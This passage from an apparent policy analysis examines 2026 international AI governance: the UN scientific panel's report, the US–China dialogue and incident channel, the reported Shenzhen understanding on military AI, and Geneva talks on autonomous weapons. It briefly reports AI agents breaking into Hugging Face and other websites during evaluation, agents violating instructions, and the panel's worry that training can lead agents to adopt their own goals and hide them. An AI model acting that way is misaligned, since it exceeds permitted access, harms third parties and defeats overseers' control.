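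The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that evidence of agents violating their instructions is growing. The gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings backed by a broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

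This is the nearest thing to a consensus assessment of AI. Governments asked for it but did not approve it, whereas they do approve the IPCC's summaries. The UN panel's findings do not need the UN's approval either, so the panel could finish within months of its appointment, but no government has to defend the findings as something its own delegates accepted. Pouget and colleagues' plan would have involved governments deeply in the UN's report, but governments have only a light influence on either report.

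The panel does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It also does not locate the point where the danger begins, which mattered most in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. It lists terrorists' use of AI to make pathogens among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, because the extent of the risk and the conditions for it remain poorly understood.

The two assessments are not independent. Bengio led both, and the panel cites the 2026 edition of the earlier report for its central argument, the "evidence dilemma". A government that distrusted one report would have little reason to treat the other as confirmation.

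The General Assembly's resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, and the panel interprets this as also excluding chemical and biological risks where they concern armed forces. As a result, no international scientific body is assessing the harms most like those addressed by earlier arms treaties.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on OpenAI's agents. The agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them, according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel's default explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty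 reassuring.

The two explanations would lead to different kinds of rules. If a company neglected its security, its own government can deal with that, as governments thought Japan should deal with Minamata. An international rule makes more sense if the cause is a training method that companies everywhere use, or if the effects cross borders. The panel warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries, the kind of finding that made mercury a subject for a treaty. Mercury negotiations began more than seven years after the assessment, so it would be unfair to call the panel a failure after five months.

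### How Washington and Beijing received the science

The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went to all 193 UN member states before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page on the UN website. Governments exchange views at these meetings but do not negotiate a binding agreement.

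Chinese institutions received the report warmly. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A commentary from Fudan University praised the experts for reaching a high degree of consensus in a very short time. Neither is a statement by the Chinese government, but Xinhua is the state news agency and would probably not have quoted Bengio's warning if Beijing had objected to it.

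The Trump administration objects less to the panel's findings than to the idea that a UN process might lead to common rules. Writing in September about the new dialogue with China, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said that talks with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. The administration may find a report less persuasive because it comes from the UN, whatever its scientific quality.

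### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China reached their first notable security understanding on AI in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments announced it, but they did not sign a treaty or provide for verification. American policy had required human control since 2022, so Biden gave nothing up. Xi probably gave up little, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war for them.

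Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using the administration's term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry published its own account, which described both in similar terms but called the first the "China-US AI Dialogue".

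Neither government has publicly explained in detail what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. Defining incidents too broadly would produce constant false alarms, while defining them too narrowly might leave officials arguing during an incident about whether to call.

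In a speech earlier in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". But in the middle of the month VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that the incident channel was not yet operational. Officials were relying on direct contact between senior people instead.

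The delay is not yet alarming. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline on 20 June 1963 and opened it on 30 August, about ten weeks later. Seven weeks had passed since the agreement on the AI channel when Reuters reported that it was not working. But the Cold War hotline limited no weapons, and the test ban that followed that summer came from separate negotiations. A working AI channel would make a government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but it would not prevent the accident.

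Meanwhile, the United States was organising other countries against China on AI. Four days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

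### What the leaders reportedly agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Bessent at length. VOA later reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so the public knows of it mainly from Bessent, an American official.

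Xi's reported words are consistent with Bessent's account but do not confirm it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could refer to weapons, or to a chatbot that escapes from its developer. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate regulations for safety.

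Bessent's statement also contains two rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would bar a drone from choosing its own target in a small skirmish. The second would allow that, and would also let a general order an offensive and leave thousands of such choices to machines. When an interviewer asked how this fitted with winning the AI race, Bessent referred only to major operations, so the narrower rule is probably the safer interpretation.

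Even that version would be hard to check. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is still involved in the decision, and no satellite could show whether he thought about it. In the weapons example, an agreement whose violations would almost never be detected lasts only if neither side much wants what it has given up. Perhaps neither side much wants a machine that launches a major war on its own, but the smaller autonomous systems that armies are buying are more attractive. On 30 September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

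Liao, who studies military rivalry, also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants this kind of risk assessment done before a catastrophic mistake. The UN panel may not do it, in which case the American and Chinese militaries would have to do it themselves or leave it to private researchers. They could start from the talks on crisis communication that their officers held in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

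Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia also met in Shenzhen that day. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that their joint written declaration repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The leaders did not put the understanding on AI in a written declaration.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

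The UN talks on autonomous weapons have run longer than any other negotiations about AI. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The parties held their seventh review conference in Geneva in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. It ended in the early hours of 21 November, a few hours after Bessent's interview.

Governments agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts will write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). This goes further than the ten extra days of talks that governments settled for in 2021, but falls well short of the binding agreement by the end of 2026 that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament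 chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. About 100 supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The talks required consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked binding rules.

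The American positions in Shenzhen and Geneva conflict less than they seem to. A promise to Xi about major operations constrains the United States little, and no court or inspector could enforce it. A binding protocol might restrict weapons the United States intends to build, and would apply to it even in wars with countries that had not signed.

The Geneva talks have had no consensus assessment to work from, and one probably would not have changed the result. Supporters of binding rules argue from law and the protection of civilians, and the governments that resist such rules do not seem to be waiting for better evidence of harm. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy. This favors the opponents, who can deploy more of the weapons under discussion with each year of talks.

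### Binding, voluntary or only reported

| Date | Agreement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | Voluntary |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons | Public statement, not binding |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Voluntary, without the United States and Britain |
| August 2025 | UN panel and Global Dialogue | Working, with no duties on AI developers or armies |
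| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced by both governments, not binding; channel not operating in mid-November |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Reported by Bessent, with no published text |
| 21 November 2026 | Two-year mandate on autonomous weapons | Formal decision to develop an instrument, whose legal force remains open |

Governments have signed one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes national defence, and does not limit what companies may build. It is therefore not evidence that governments can agree to limit AI as they limited missiles or poison gas.

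Governments have adopted stronger rules at home. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists several similar ones. South Korea's law and a Chinese standards framework both single out systems trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP. California requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and New York's new law sets a deadline of about 72 hours. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release.

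The article treats these similarities as evidence that governments fear the same disasters. Governments may also have copied each other's rules, and a shared threshold for reporting is much weaker than a shared limit. The ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose is one hundredth of the level at which systems begin to receive special attention under the South Korean and Chinese rules. National rules could still make a treaty easier. But a government can repeal its own law without other governments' consent, and New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

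Neither a dialogue nor a decision to write an instrument is a treaty, so neither scientific reports nor talks between leaders have yet been shown to work as a route to an AI treaty. The reports have not led governments to negotiate limits, and the American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other, and perhaps to keep a promise that nobody can check. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

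### What prompted the talks

The dates in 2026 make it possible to test some explanations for the US–China dialogue.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Second edition of the International AI Safety Report |
| May | Bessent announces a planned US–China protocol on rogue actors |
| 1 July | UN panel's preliminary report |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 September | Bessent discusses an incident channel with Chinese officials |
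| 21 September | UN panel's brief on the break-in |
| 25 September | White House announces the dialogue and the channel |

The UN panel's brief came too late to have started the talks on a channel. Bessent had already held his pre-summit meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before, and the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials also announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met. The July report came early enough, but neither Bessent nor Trump mentions it or the International AI Safety Report in their reported remarks. Those remarks are mostly short quotations from interviews and speeches, so the omission is only weak evidence that officials had not read either report.

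The summer's incidents are a more plausible cause. By November OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had also hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, argued for a hotline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* because the victim's government would not know whether it was under attack if something similar reached an American or Chinese power grid. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters the purpose was to keep incidents and misunderstandings from turning into national security crises. But AFP and LaRoche, not Bessent, made the connection to OpenAI.

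Bessent's remarks don't fit that explanation well. In his CNBC interview he claimed that any AI-based attack "comes from" Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. He may have been thinking only of deliberate attacks, but if his policy had been a response to OpenAI's accidents, he would probably have remembered them.

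In May, before any of the incidents, he had also told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Neither government gains if a terrorist uses AI, so they could agree on this without trusting each other much. They also agreed without a settled scientific assessment. Two months later, the UN panel listed the chemical and biological part of this danger among the questions that scientists could not yet answer with confidence.

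The incidents may therefore have changed what the two governments discussed more than whether they talked. The subject was terrorists in May and warnings about accidents by September. That would give some support to Chesterman's argument about crises, though both the crisis and its result were much weaker than those he describes.

Commercial and strategic rivalry seems to have limited the talks. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve them, much as Bethe's panel saw an American lead as a reason for a test ban. A leader who feels ahead can risk talking, but he may also see little to gain from a limit. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", and told Fox News that he would not accept regulation that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. As in the combined example, a government that values AI's benefits that highly would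 need very strong evidence of danger before it wanted a ban.

Bessent said the two sides' agreement that a human must be involved in any major military operation had "nothing to do with competition." Schelling and Halperin described this kind of common interest between rivals, but they would also have wanted to know how each side could tell whether the other was keeping its word.
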